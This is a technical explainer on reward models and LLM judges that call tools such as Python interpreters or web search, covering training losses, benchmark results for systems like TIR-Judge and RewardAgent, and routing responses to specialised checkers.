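# Training reward models to decide when and how to call tools

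## What a tool-calling reward model is

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers in place of human judges, because training requires judgments far faster than people can supply them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy model, so that its answers earn higher scores. The policy model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates.

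Most reward models take only the text of a prompt and an answer, and output a score or a verdict. A tool-calling reward model can first run a short program, search the web or inspect a file, then base its decision partly on the result.

### Scores from preference pairs

The older design produces a single number. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They train it on preference pairs, each of which holds two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The mathematics goes back to Bradley and Terry, who in 1952 modeled the outcome of a comparison as depending only on the difference between two scores:

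$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the pairwise ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47. Under the model, this difference of 0.01 means a 50.2% chance that the correct answer is better. The pair's loss is 0.688, compared with 0.693 if the two scores were equal.

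The third answer repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66. The correct answer scored 0.18 lower, so its probability drops to 45.5% and the loss rises to 0.787. If the model had scored the correct answer two points above this one, the loss would be 0.127.

Training on such a pair pushes the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the probability, so the push is strong for pairs the model ranks wrongly and weak for pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself. The loss also does not constrain how the model arrives at the right order. If longer answers tend to win in the training data, the model can reach a low loss by favoring length, without checking the physics.

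### Judges that write before they decide

The other design, a judge, keeps the language model's ability to write. It receives instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as the letter of the better answer. The ability to write matters for tool use because a tool call is text, and a model that can only output a score cannot produce one. The two designs can be combined. Themis, presented in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), writes out its tool calls and then produces a number through a scalar layer, trained with the same ranking loss.

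In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to judge answers in three formats. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer, from 1 to 10 in their prompt. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two answers, and in listwise judging, the best of three or more. The judge never sees a reference answer, which makes the job harder than marking against a key.

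The format affects how many judgments are needed. Finding the best of 32 answers takes 32 pointwise scorings, 31 pairwise comparisons in a knockout, or 496 comparisons if every answer is compared with every other. A single listwise judgment would also be enough, but the judge would have to distinguish between 32 answers at once. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) considered this impractical for language-model judges and drew pairs from their sets of 32 instead. If the judge can use tools, each judgment may also involve tool calls.

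The simplest way to use the verdicts is best-of-N, which samples N answers from a policy model and keeps the one the reward model rates highest. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this with 32 answers per prompt in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. Best-of-N requires no training of the policy model, but it needs a robust reward model. Frick and colleagues point out that a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

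Developers can also use the verdicts to train the policy model. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates of limited size make the high-scoring answers more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy model directly on pairs of answers. A judge can label the better answer in each pair, and training raises its probability relative to that of the worse one.

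### Where reading is not enough

In a simple example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt was to write a letter in English, all in capitals, to a friend who had recently moved away. The letter O had to appear at least 40 times. There were two candidate answers, A and B.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, judged the two answers by text alone. It counted the Os in answer A phrase by phrase, finding one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. Its subtotals add up to 26, but it wrote 23. It counted 20 for answer B. It marked both answers as meeting the capitals requirement and both as falling short of 40 Os. It then wrote that B's 20 was more than A's 23, and chose B.

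TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained from the same base model, wrote a short Python script that counted the capital Os in each answer and compared each answer with an upper-case copy of itself. The counts were 58 and 60, both well above the threshold. The comparison returned true for A and false for B, which contains the lower-case word "remember", so TIR-Judge chose A.

One example cannot show how often the problem arises, so accuracy figures are more useful. The example comes from a collection that Frick and colleagues built on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. In 2024, they tested reward models and judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from this collection. None scored above 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Stronger models do better but still make mistakes. Xu and colleagues measured 75.0% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with text alone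 and 84.0% when it could run Python.

In the letter-counting example, the judge had all the information it needed and failed only at the computation, so better reasoning would have fixed the error. Often, though, the judge lacks the evidence, and better reasoning can't supply it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gaps. One concerns the state of the outside world, such as whether a code patch runs, what a database now contains, or what a web page shows today. The other concerns facts that the judge never learned or that have changed since, such as the current prescribing information for a drug.

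### The loop

A tool-calling judge alternates between writing and reading results. Write x for the prompt together with the candidate answers, and s for the record so far, which starts out empty. At step k the judge J writes some reasoning w_k and a piece of code c_k. The interpreter I runs the code and returns an observation o_k. All three then join the record. In notation adapted from Xu and colleagues, with ⊕ for "append":

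$$(w_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus w_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

After some last step T, the judge gives its verdict a, again conditioned on everything so far:

$$a \sim J(x \oplus s_T)$$

In the letter example, T is 1. The reasoning w_1 is a plan to check capitals and count Os, c_1 is the script, o_1 is the printed counts, and a is "A". The complete record, including the verdict, is called a trajectory. Nearly all the training methods in this field use trajectories.

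The judge writes code between agreed markers. A separate program runs the code and inserts the output, called an observation, into the text, and the judge continues from there. The judge can misread or ignore an observation just as it can any other text in its context.

You et al. describe a more general version of this loop. The judge's actions include retrieving a document, probing a software environment or handing part of the check to another model, and the record can be a summary instead of a full transcript. The number of steps can be fixed beforehand or left to the judge.

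### Four decisions

The judge's tool policy is its learned rule for deciding whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what input to give it, and when to stop. Li and colleagues described nearly the same set of choices for Themis in 2023. It helps to consider these choices separately because a judge can get one right and another wrong.

A judge can make a tool call it doesn't need or skip one that would have corrected its verdict. Running Python to decide which of two condolence notes is warmer, for example, would usually take time without improving the verdict. A judge that counts the Os by eye when it has an interpreter available has skipped a call. Final accuracy alone doesn't directly show either error, because a judge can still reach the right verdict after making a needless call or guess right after skipping a useful one.

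TIR-Judge has only a Python interpreter, so it has little choice about which tool to call, whereas Themis can choose among seven, including a calculator, a translator, a calendar and Google search.

Errors in the input are the most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose the script in the letter example had counted Os without testing for capitals. It would have run without an error message and put B ahead by 60 to 58, which would look like hard evidence for the wrong answer. A clean run shows that the code was valid, but not that it tested the right thing.

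Even capable models have trouble knowing when to stop calling tools. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 93.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, when it judged pairs by text alone, but 90.1% with a code interpreter. Xu and colleagues attribute such drops to a cap on the number of turns, since the model sometimes made too many calls and in some cases never finished properly.

A designer can also settle any of these questions in advance, for example by running the same search for every answer. Such fixed procedures leave the model little or no tool policy to learn, but You et al. count them as agentic judging as long as the results are used to reach the verdict.

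### Making tool calls versus grading them

Reward models that call tools are easy to confuse with reward models that grade another model's tool calls. In 2025, two research groups independently published reward models of the second kind, both named ToolRM, and neither model calls tools itself.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (*ToolRM*, 2025) trained scalar models that read a list of available functions, a conversation and a proposed call, and return a score. Of the 1,500 wrong calls in their test set, 650 have an incorrect parameter value, such as a player_count of 5 where the correct value is 6. Another model, also called ToolRM, by Li, Tu and colleagues (*One Model to Critique Them All*, 2025), is a judge that reads two candidate responses from a tool-using assistant, reasons about them in text and picks the better one. Neither ToolRM executes the calls it evaluates.

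Papers in this area differ in which model calls the tools. In the ToolRM papers, the policy model calls them, and the reward model grades a record of those calls. In TIR-Judge and Themis, the reward model calls tools itself, and the answer it grades may involve no tool use at all, such as a letter to a friend. A system can also do both. For example, a judge might open a folder to check whether a software agent saved the file it reported saving, which is calling a tool in order to grade tool use.

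### The usual benchmarks

Five test sets recur in this literature. Most of their items consist of a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the basic measure is how often the model ranks the better answer higher.

- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, covers chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 prompts, many of them with a worse answer whose fault anyone can verify, such as a bug in code.
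- RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors and resists attractive style; in its hard setting the wrong answer is the longer or more elaborately formatted one.
- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding with an objectively correct answer in each, and shows every pair twice in opposite orders, counting contradictory verdicts as errors.
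- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 human preference votes with a separate set of answers that programs have marked right or wrong, and its designers checked its measures against the quality of policy models after training.
- IFBench, from Peng and colleagues, has 444 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint in the instructions and the other breaks at least one; in 264 of them it breaks exactly one.

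A Python interpreter is clearly useful for the mathematics and coding parts of these sets, and for IFBench constraints on length, format or keywords. It is much less useful for predicting human votes about chat.

Scores on these benchmarks also go out of date quickly. When Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5 for Kimi-K3 and 90.9 for Qwen 3.6-27B. A tool that raised a judge's score from 60 to 70 could add at most seven points to a judge that already scores 93.

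## Choosing between prompting a judge and training it

A developer can make a tool-calling judge out of almost any capable language model by describing the tools in a prompt. This needs no training data, and the developer can switch to a better model when one comes out. Training requires labeled preference pairs, GPUs and access to the model's weights, so it is worthwhile only if it provides an advantage that a good prompt doesn't.

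Prompted judges differ in how much they leave to the model. Some developers write a fixed procedure, and the model only fills in the steps. Others give the model tools and a short instruction, so its existing tendencies determine when and how it calls them. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, fixed procedures did clearly better. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

### Prompting with a fixed procedure

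Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a pairwise judge that runs off-the-shelf OpenAI models through a fixed procedure. The system first asks a language model a few set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help to check it, and uses the replies to decide which of three tools to run. If no tool fits, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary text-only judge, the baseline. If a tool fits only one of the two answers, it chooses at random between the baseline and the tools.

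The fact checker splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support, up to three times per claim by default. The code tool sends the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests, and passes on only the interpreter's final conclusion. The math checker uses the same interpreter with a different prompt, because the general code tool did not work well on math in early trials. A language model then reads both answers and the tool results, and picks one of the answers.

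In this design, the model has very little control over when and how tools are called. It classifies the text, and the developers' rules determine most of the remaining tool use, with at most one call per tool for each answer.

Parts of RewardBench were too easy to show an improvement, since GPT-4o with a minimal prompt already got more than 97% of the simple coding pairs right. Findeis and colleagues therefore made three harder sets. For the factual set, they took 100 prompts from LongFact, which asks for long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, into one of them. The coding set pairs reference solutions to 310 competition problems from APPS with GPT-4 solutions that fail. The math set takes 116 GSM8K word problems that GPT-4o had gotten wrong and pairs its answers with the correct ones.

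The tools helped most on code. GPT-4o with a long prompt went from 38% to 72%, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 went from 31% to 71%. Guessing would give 50%, but without tools every judge preferred the wrong solution more often than the right one. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favored text resembling their own output, since GPT-4 had written all the wrong solutions. If so, part of the gain came from correcting a bias that this dataset triggers, and the gain would probably be smaller on pairs written by a single model.

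On the long factual answers, GPT-4o with a minimal prompt rose from 63% to 81% with tools. But GPT-4o with the long prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, scored 78% without any tools and 80% with them. A better prompt was therefore worth 15 of the 18 points. The remaining gain for the long prompt comes to about two pairs out of 100. (Human annotators, when they picked a side, were right 77% of the time.)

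Tools gave mixed results on math. On the GSM8K pairs, the judges with tools scored around 56%, and the long prompt without tools beat all of them. On RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems, tools raised the score from 87.9% to 92.6% with the long prompt and from 75.4% to 92.8% with the minimal one. The difference may be because the GSM8K set contains only problems that GPT-4o had failed, and GPT-4o was also the judge. If a model misreads a word problem, it will use Python to compute the wrong quantity.

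Outside these areas, the tools offered little benefit and could lower accuracy. On RewardBench's chat and safety pairs, the system fell back on the baseline 73.9% of the time and lost less than two points. On the simple coding pairs, it lost up to nine. Findeis and colleagues read 30 chat and safety pairs where a tool had run and the verdict was wrong. In nine of them, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request, then chose the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the baseline was also wrong, so the tool had failed to correct an existing error.

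### Leaving the choice to the model

Findeis and colleagues also tried GPT-4o without the procedure. They gave it the code interpreter and web search, kept the same judging prompts and let it decide which tools to call. It did no better than GPT-4o without tools on any of four datasets, and sometimes did worse. With the long prompt it often ignored the required output format, so there was no verdict to read.

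Xu and colleagues ran a similar test to get untrained baselines for TIR-Judge. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash a Python interpreter and told them they could use it. Each cell below shows accuracy with text alone, then with Python. The PPE column covers only the part of that benchmark with checkable answers.

| Untrained judge | Format | PPE | IFBench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
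| Qwen3-8B | pairwise | 65.5 → 65.7 | 61.3 → 52.5 | 87.0 → 86.2 | 67.5 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | pointwise | 61.1 → 56.7 | 55.9 → 27.1 | 79.2 → 78.0 | 64.9 → 59.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | pairwise | 74.8 → 78.0 | 69.3 → 68.5 | 93.4 → 90.1 | 75.4 → 74.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | pointwise | 61.9 → 67.1 | 51.6 → 53.0 | 80.7 → 81.3 | 66.9 → 66.5 |

The Python interpreter helped Qwen3-8B with calculation, but losses elsewhere reduced its average gain on PPE to 0.2 points. The model gained 5.0 points on math and 2.4 on instructions that a program can check, and lost 3.5 on programming and a little on the two knowledge sets.

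The losses could have several causes. The turn limit may not fully explain Gemini's, because it should matter mainly in chat, where Python helps little, and Gemini lost almost as much on RewardBench's reasoning pairs (3.9 points) as on ordinary chat (4.1).

Xu and colleagues blame weak code for Qwen's results, but the syntax and format error rates they recorded (4.95% and 0.97%) are far too low to explain its 28.8-point fall on IFBench. A tie earned half a point in pointwise judging, so a judge that gave every answer a 5 would have scored 50%. To score only 27.1%, Qwen must have often rated the worse answer higher or failed to return a usable score. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that some scripts ran cleanly but tested the wrong condition. These wouldn't be counted as errors, and they could mislead the judge on this kind of instruction.

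The prompts also differed. The text-only versions included instructions to reason in writing first and to consider whether an answer was harmless, and the tool versions left out both. Dropping the harmlessness instruction seems to have mattered little, since Qwen's pairwise accuracy on safety rose slightly and Gemini's fell by one point. Dropping the reasoning instruction might have mattered more, and it means the table doesn't measure the effect of Python alone.

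Even so, the table is the best argument for training a small judge. A judge built on the same Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 on PPE in pairwise judging after reinforcement learning, ten points higher than the untrained model with the same tool.

### What newer models change

GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are old, so a test on them may understate what prompting can do. Two benchmarks from 2026 used newer models.

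*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. The judge could look things up for the search tasks and inspect the end state of the environment for the others. The researchers wrote no elaborate procedure and let the model decide when and how to call tools. Access to tools raised the F1 of GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 by an average of 0.13, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. This is a solid gain without training, but the average with tools was still only 0.72.

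Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results in *AgentHorizon*. They had people record themselves carrying out pairs of computer tasks with slightly different instructions, then swapped the instructions to create convincing failures. In one recording, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then does the recoloring and export as requested. The median recording has 121 steps.

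Judges either received the whole recording in one prompt or worked as coding agents that could choose which screenshots to open. The scores below are for the 528 hardest items and weight accuracy on successful and failed recordings equally, so guessing gives 50.

| Judge | Whole recording in one prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 |
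| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 |

GPT-5.5 went from mediocre to best, while three open-weight models got worse. Qwen 3.6 27B lost points because it rejected more successful recordings. Its accuracy on those fell from 93.8% to 75.3%, while its accuracy on failed recordings rose only from 61.5% to 65.4%.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the tools, because GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and the Qwen models in OpenCode, and the two programs choose screenshots and manage long contexts differently. The tools also provided only another way to read the same recording, whereas in AJ-Bench they could reveal facts missing from the agent's transcript, which is probably why the gains there were more consistent.

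Newer judges may also need less carefully worded prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares three levels of prompt detail on a classification task without tools, using models such as GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.8%, while GPT-4o gained 15 points from a longer prompt. But most items were easy, and accuracy on the ambiguous ones ranged from 61.8% to 66.3%.

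Neither AJ-Bench nor AgentHorizon tested a judge trained for tool use, so they can't show how much better a trained judge would do than a prompted one. They do show that the best prompted judges have improved, which means a trained judge must now perform better to justify the training.

### Trained and prompted judges side by side

In their survey, You et al. compare five judges that carry out explicit checks with three text-only judges, RRM, RM-R1 and Think-RM, that are trained to reason before deciding. They put all eight in one table, using published scores where they could and running the public code to fill the gaps.

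| Judge | How it checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | trained tool use | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| RewardAgent | prompted checks around a trained scalar model | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | prompted checkers | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | prompted tool use | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis 7B | trained tool use | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
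| Think-RM 7B | text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM 7B | text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 7B | text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

You et al. conclude that agentic judges have no uniform advantage, and they report that the best text-only judges match or slightly beat TIR-Judge on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench comparison seems to rest on a mix-up. The 66.7 they list for TIR-Judge matches, category by category, what Xu et al. reported for a 4B version that scores answers one at a time. The other two numbers in the row come from Xu et al.'s 8B pairwise judge, which scored 72.0 on JudgeBench. With that figure, TIR-Judge leads on all three benchmarks.

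Themis was also trained to use tools, but it performs at about chance here. Findeis and colleagues got a similar result on their own data, where it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%. They say their setup may have been at fault, and that the Themis code tool relies on unit tests, which ordinary preference pairs don't include. Still, two groups got the same result independently, so a judge trained on one set of tools and data may be useless on another.

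Two prompted systems run on Qwen3-8B, Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent, scored lower on RM-Bench and JudgeBench than the same model did when Xu and colleagues gave it a simple prompt and no tools. Multi-Agent Verification uses several prompted checkers that each approve or reject one aspect of an answer, while VerifiAgent picks a tool according to the type of reasoning. Different teams ran these tests under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that more structure always helps.

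All three benchmarks use fixed pairs of answers, and a judge can assess most of the pairs correctly by reasoning alone. You et al. acknowledge that these tests only partly capture the value of looking for evidence. A judge could rank quite differently when it has to check a database.

### When each choice makes sense

It makes little sense to train a tool policy before trying two cheaper improvements, a longer prompt and a stronger model. A longer prompt closed most of the gap on long factual answers, and in AgentHorizon, Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools beat the weaker GPT-5.4 mini with them.

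Prompting is also the better choice when the developer already knows which check to run. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen and Llama judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters assessed answers to factual questions with and without retrieved text. Retrieval improved accuracy by 3 to 44 points in all 32 combinations of judge, question set and answering model. These judges are about as small as the Qwen3-8B that did so badly with Python, but they did not have to write code or decide whether to search.

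Some developers can't train a judge because they use a closed model through an API or have too few labels. *RewardHarness* (2026) gives them an option between prompting and training. It leaves the models frozen and uses about 100 preference examples to build and refine a library of tools and written skills. A coordinating model then picks what each case needs from that library. TIR-Judge, by comparison, needed about 26,000 training examples.

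Training is attractive when the judge must be small, for instance to deliver many verdicts cheaply or run on private data, and when the right call varies too much from case to case for a fixed rule. Computing costs are a minor obstacle at this size. Xu and colleagues put them at about $340 to $690 for an 8B judge, including any teacher-model fees. Reliable labels and a safe place to run code will probably cost more, and a new base model or set of tools may mean paying again.

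A developer who is still unsure whether to prompt or train can test the same judge on a few hundred labeled pairs with no tool, with a required tool call, and with the choice left to the judge. If requiring the call works best, the judge is skipping useful calls when given the choice, and a fixed rule may be enough to fix that. If requiring it helps on some kinds of pairs and hurts on others, and the judge can't tell which are which, it is worth training the judge to decide when to call. If requiring it doesn't help on any kind of pair, the judge is probably writing bad inputs or misreading the results, and training it only on when to call wouldn't fix that.

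## Routing responses to specialized checkers

A single judge that decides when to call a tool, writes the call and interprets the result can go wrong at each step. Some designers therefore divide the work between a router, which picks the checks for each case, and separate checkers, which carry them out. Each checker can follow a procedure suited to its job, and developers can test or train the router by itself.

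RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues released in February 2025, routes responses to specialized checkers. They built it from prompted language models and ArmoRM, an existing scalar reward model that supplies a base score, without training any part themselves.

### How RewardAgent scores an answer

The router is a language model that reads the user's instruction and short, hand-written descriptions of two checks. It should pick the constraint check if the instruction sets requirements on length, keywords, format and so on, and the factuality check if an answer might contain factual claims. It can pick one, both or neither. The router isn't given the answers, so it has to predict from the instruction whether they will contain such claims. Findeis and colleagues' system instead bases its routing on questions about each answer.

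Older fact checkers such as FActScore look up every claim in a text, which takes many searches. RewardAgent's factuality checker looks up only claims on which two answers differ. A language model lists the most important contradictions and writes a search query for each. The system collects evidence, and the model then scores both answers for accuracy. If both answers give the same wrong date, the checker misses the error. This doesn't affect how the pair should be ranked, but it means the score doesn't measure how accurate either answer is.

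The evidence can come from Google or from the language model's memory. Peng and colleagues used memory by default, so only the instruction checker calls a tool in that setup. Using live search instead slightly lowered the overall score.

The instruction checker checks hard constraints, which are those a program can test, such as a word limit. It extracts them from the instruction and writes a Python function for each one that takes the answer and returns true or false. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. The answer's score is the share of constraints it meets.

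A last component, the judger, adds everything up:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{RM}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

Here r_RM is the base reward model's score for answer y to instruction x, and λ is that score's weight. A_x is the set of checkers the router picked for x, a_i is checker i's score, and w_i is that checker's weight.

Here is an invented example, with invented scores. The instruction is to explain who first reached the South Pole, and when, in at most 50 words and without commas. Answer A correctly names Roald Amundsen and 1911 but contains a comma. Answer B follows both rules but credits Robert Scott, in 1912. The base reward model slightly prefers B and gives it 0.7, against 0.6 for A. The router picks both checks. The factuality checker gives A a 1 and B a 0. The instruction checker gives A 0.5, for meeting one constraint out of two, and B a 1. With every weight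 at 1, the totals are:

$$r(A) = 0.6 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.1, \qquad r(B) = 0.7 + 0 + 1 = 1.7$$

A wins. If the router had skipped the factuality check, B would have won by 1.7 to 1.1. A's win also depends on the weight on factuality, which must be above 0.6 if the other weights stay at 1.

Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.0. This gives the checkers equal influence only if their scores are on the same scale, and it isn't clear that they were. The paper describes a factuality score from 0 to 1, but the prompt in its appendix uses a scale of 1 to 10. Without rescaling, a one-point difference in factuality would count as much as the difference between meeting every constraint and meeting none.

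### What the checkers contribute

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench. They chose the first two for their factual errors and built the third around constraints, so the tests suit the two checkers well. RewardAgent running on GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5%, against 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini judging directly. The best of the other judges, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.1%. A version of RewardAgent built on Llama3-8B, with a 7B coding model to write the constraint checks, scored 63.2%.

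Peng and colleagues then replaced the checkers, one at a time, with a single request to the same language model to score the response. The experiment therefore compares each checking procedure with a direct score from the model.

| Version | RM-Bench, GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench, GPT-4o mini | IFBench, GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench, Llama | JudgeBench, Llama | IFBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
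| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Without factuality checker | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Without instruction checker | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Without either | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Checker fixed per benchmark | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

In the GPT-4o mini version, each checker matters mostly for the errors it was built to catch. Removing the factuality checker lowers the RM-Bench score from 73.1 to 54.0, and removing the instruction checker lowers the IFBench score from 75.5 to 60.4.

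The 19-point drop on RM-Bench is surprising because the factuality checker had no outside information. GPT-4o mini already had the knowledge it needed, and used it better when it focused on the disputed claims. Part of the gain may come from seeing the two answers side by side, which the replacement scorer apparently did not.

The gains are also limited to what the checkers can test. You et al. ran the Llama version on all of RM-Bench, and it scored 58.3% on math and 54.5% on code, where neither checker tests whether the answer is correct. A perfect router wouldn't have helped much there, since it can only choose among the existing checkers.

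### How much routing errors cost

The last row of the table shows what Peng and colleagues call the oracle setting, in which they bypassed the router and always ran the factuality checker on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the instruction checker on IFBench. This setting uses a single choice per benchmark, which a developer could write as a one-line rule. An oracle usually makes the best choice for each item, so an ideal router might score even higher.

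Even so, the rule beat the router every time. The difference was only 2 to 4 points with GPT-4o mini, but with Llama it was 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench. With the rule, the Llama version was better than the GPT-4o mini version on both benchmarks, so most of its weakness seems to have come from the routing. On JudgeBench, the routed Llama system did worse than the one with no checkers.

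The score of 73.1 on JudgeBench deserves some caution because it is remarkably high for a system that relies on the memory of an 8B model. GPT-4o scored 64.6 on the same questions when it judged directly.

The gap could come from skipped calls, needless calls or both. A needless call can distort the total score as well as waste time, because the checker's score is included in the total. If the router calls the constraint checker on a plain factual question, the checker may invent a constraint and mark the better answer down for breaking it. The table shows slight evidence of this, as the GPT-4o mini version gained 1.6 points on RM-Bench without the instruction checker.

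*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger language model routes better, using about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each prompt came with one good answer and three worse ones. The language model read the prompt, the answers and descriptions of 50 existing reward models, then picked one reward model to score the answers. Picking at random gave 78.4% accuracy, and always using the best single reward model gave 87.2%. GPT-4o as router reached 88.2% and GPT-5.1 reached 90.4%, while a perfect choice every time would have given 93.5%.

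GPT-5.1 achieved about half of the possible gain over using one good reward model for everything, a difference of around 13 prompts. GPT-4o gained only about four prompts, which could easily be chance. Routing helps little when one option is already right on nearly every prompt. It matters more in RewardAgent, where the two checkers do quite different jobs.

If the router in Feng and colleagues' full system decides that no existing checker fits, the system writes a new one in Python or downloads a suitable reward model from the internet. The router is no longer limited to a fixed set of checkers, but it still depends on descriptions. Feng and colleagues warn that the pages describing downloadable models can be out of date, and that someone could write a misleading one to get the router to select a model.

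### What it takes to train a router

In RewardAgent, the list of checkers, their descriptions and their weights are all fixed by hand. The router has a description of what each checker is for, but no record of how well it works. For example, a checker might handle word limits perfectly but often fail on nested lists, and the router would see the same description for both tasks. Training could teach the router how reliable each checker is on each kind of task.

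The training data would have to show which checks lead to the right verdict in each case. RewardAgent's formula makes it possible to produce such data with fairly little computation. The checkers don't affect each other, so a developer could run each one once on every labeled pair, then calculate the verdict for every combination. In the South Pole example, the base score picks B, both alone and with the constraint check. Adding the factuality check changes the verdict to A, with or without the constraint check. The label for this pair would be "factuality only", the smallest combination that gets it right. Such labels are noisy, because a checker can reach the right verdict by luck.

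Peng and colleagues left a better router and adjustable weights to future work, and a 2026 survey by You and colleagues still lists learned routing rules as a future direction. The trained systems closest to this choose between whole reward models.

One is BayesianRouter, by Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*. They ran four small reward models on 50,402 labeled preference pairs and recorded which models got each pair right, about 200,000 verdicts in all. The router reads the prompt and both answers, and a small language model turns them into a list of numbers, h. Each reward model n has its own learned list, e_n, and its predicted ability on this pair is the product s_n = h · e_n. Whenever model n was right about a pair and model m was wrong, training minimizes

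$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_n - s_m)$$

This is the same pairwise ranking loss, applied to reward models instead of answers. A second objective trains the router to predict separately whether each model will be right, so it can also learn from pairs on which all four models agree.

Wu and Lu tested the router on pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so perfect routing would score 100%. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the training sources, the router scored 90.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, which it had not seen, it scored 87.9%, compared with 87.7% for the best single model, a difference of about eight pairs in 2,939. The router learned much about which model to trust on HelpSteer3, but almost none of this helped on RewardBench 2.

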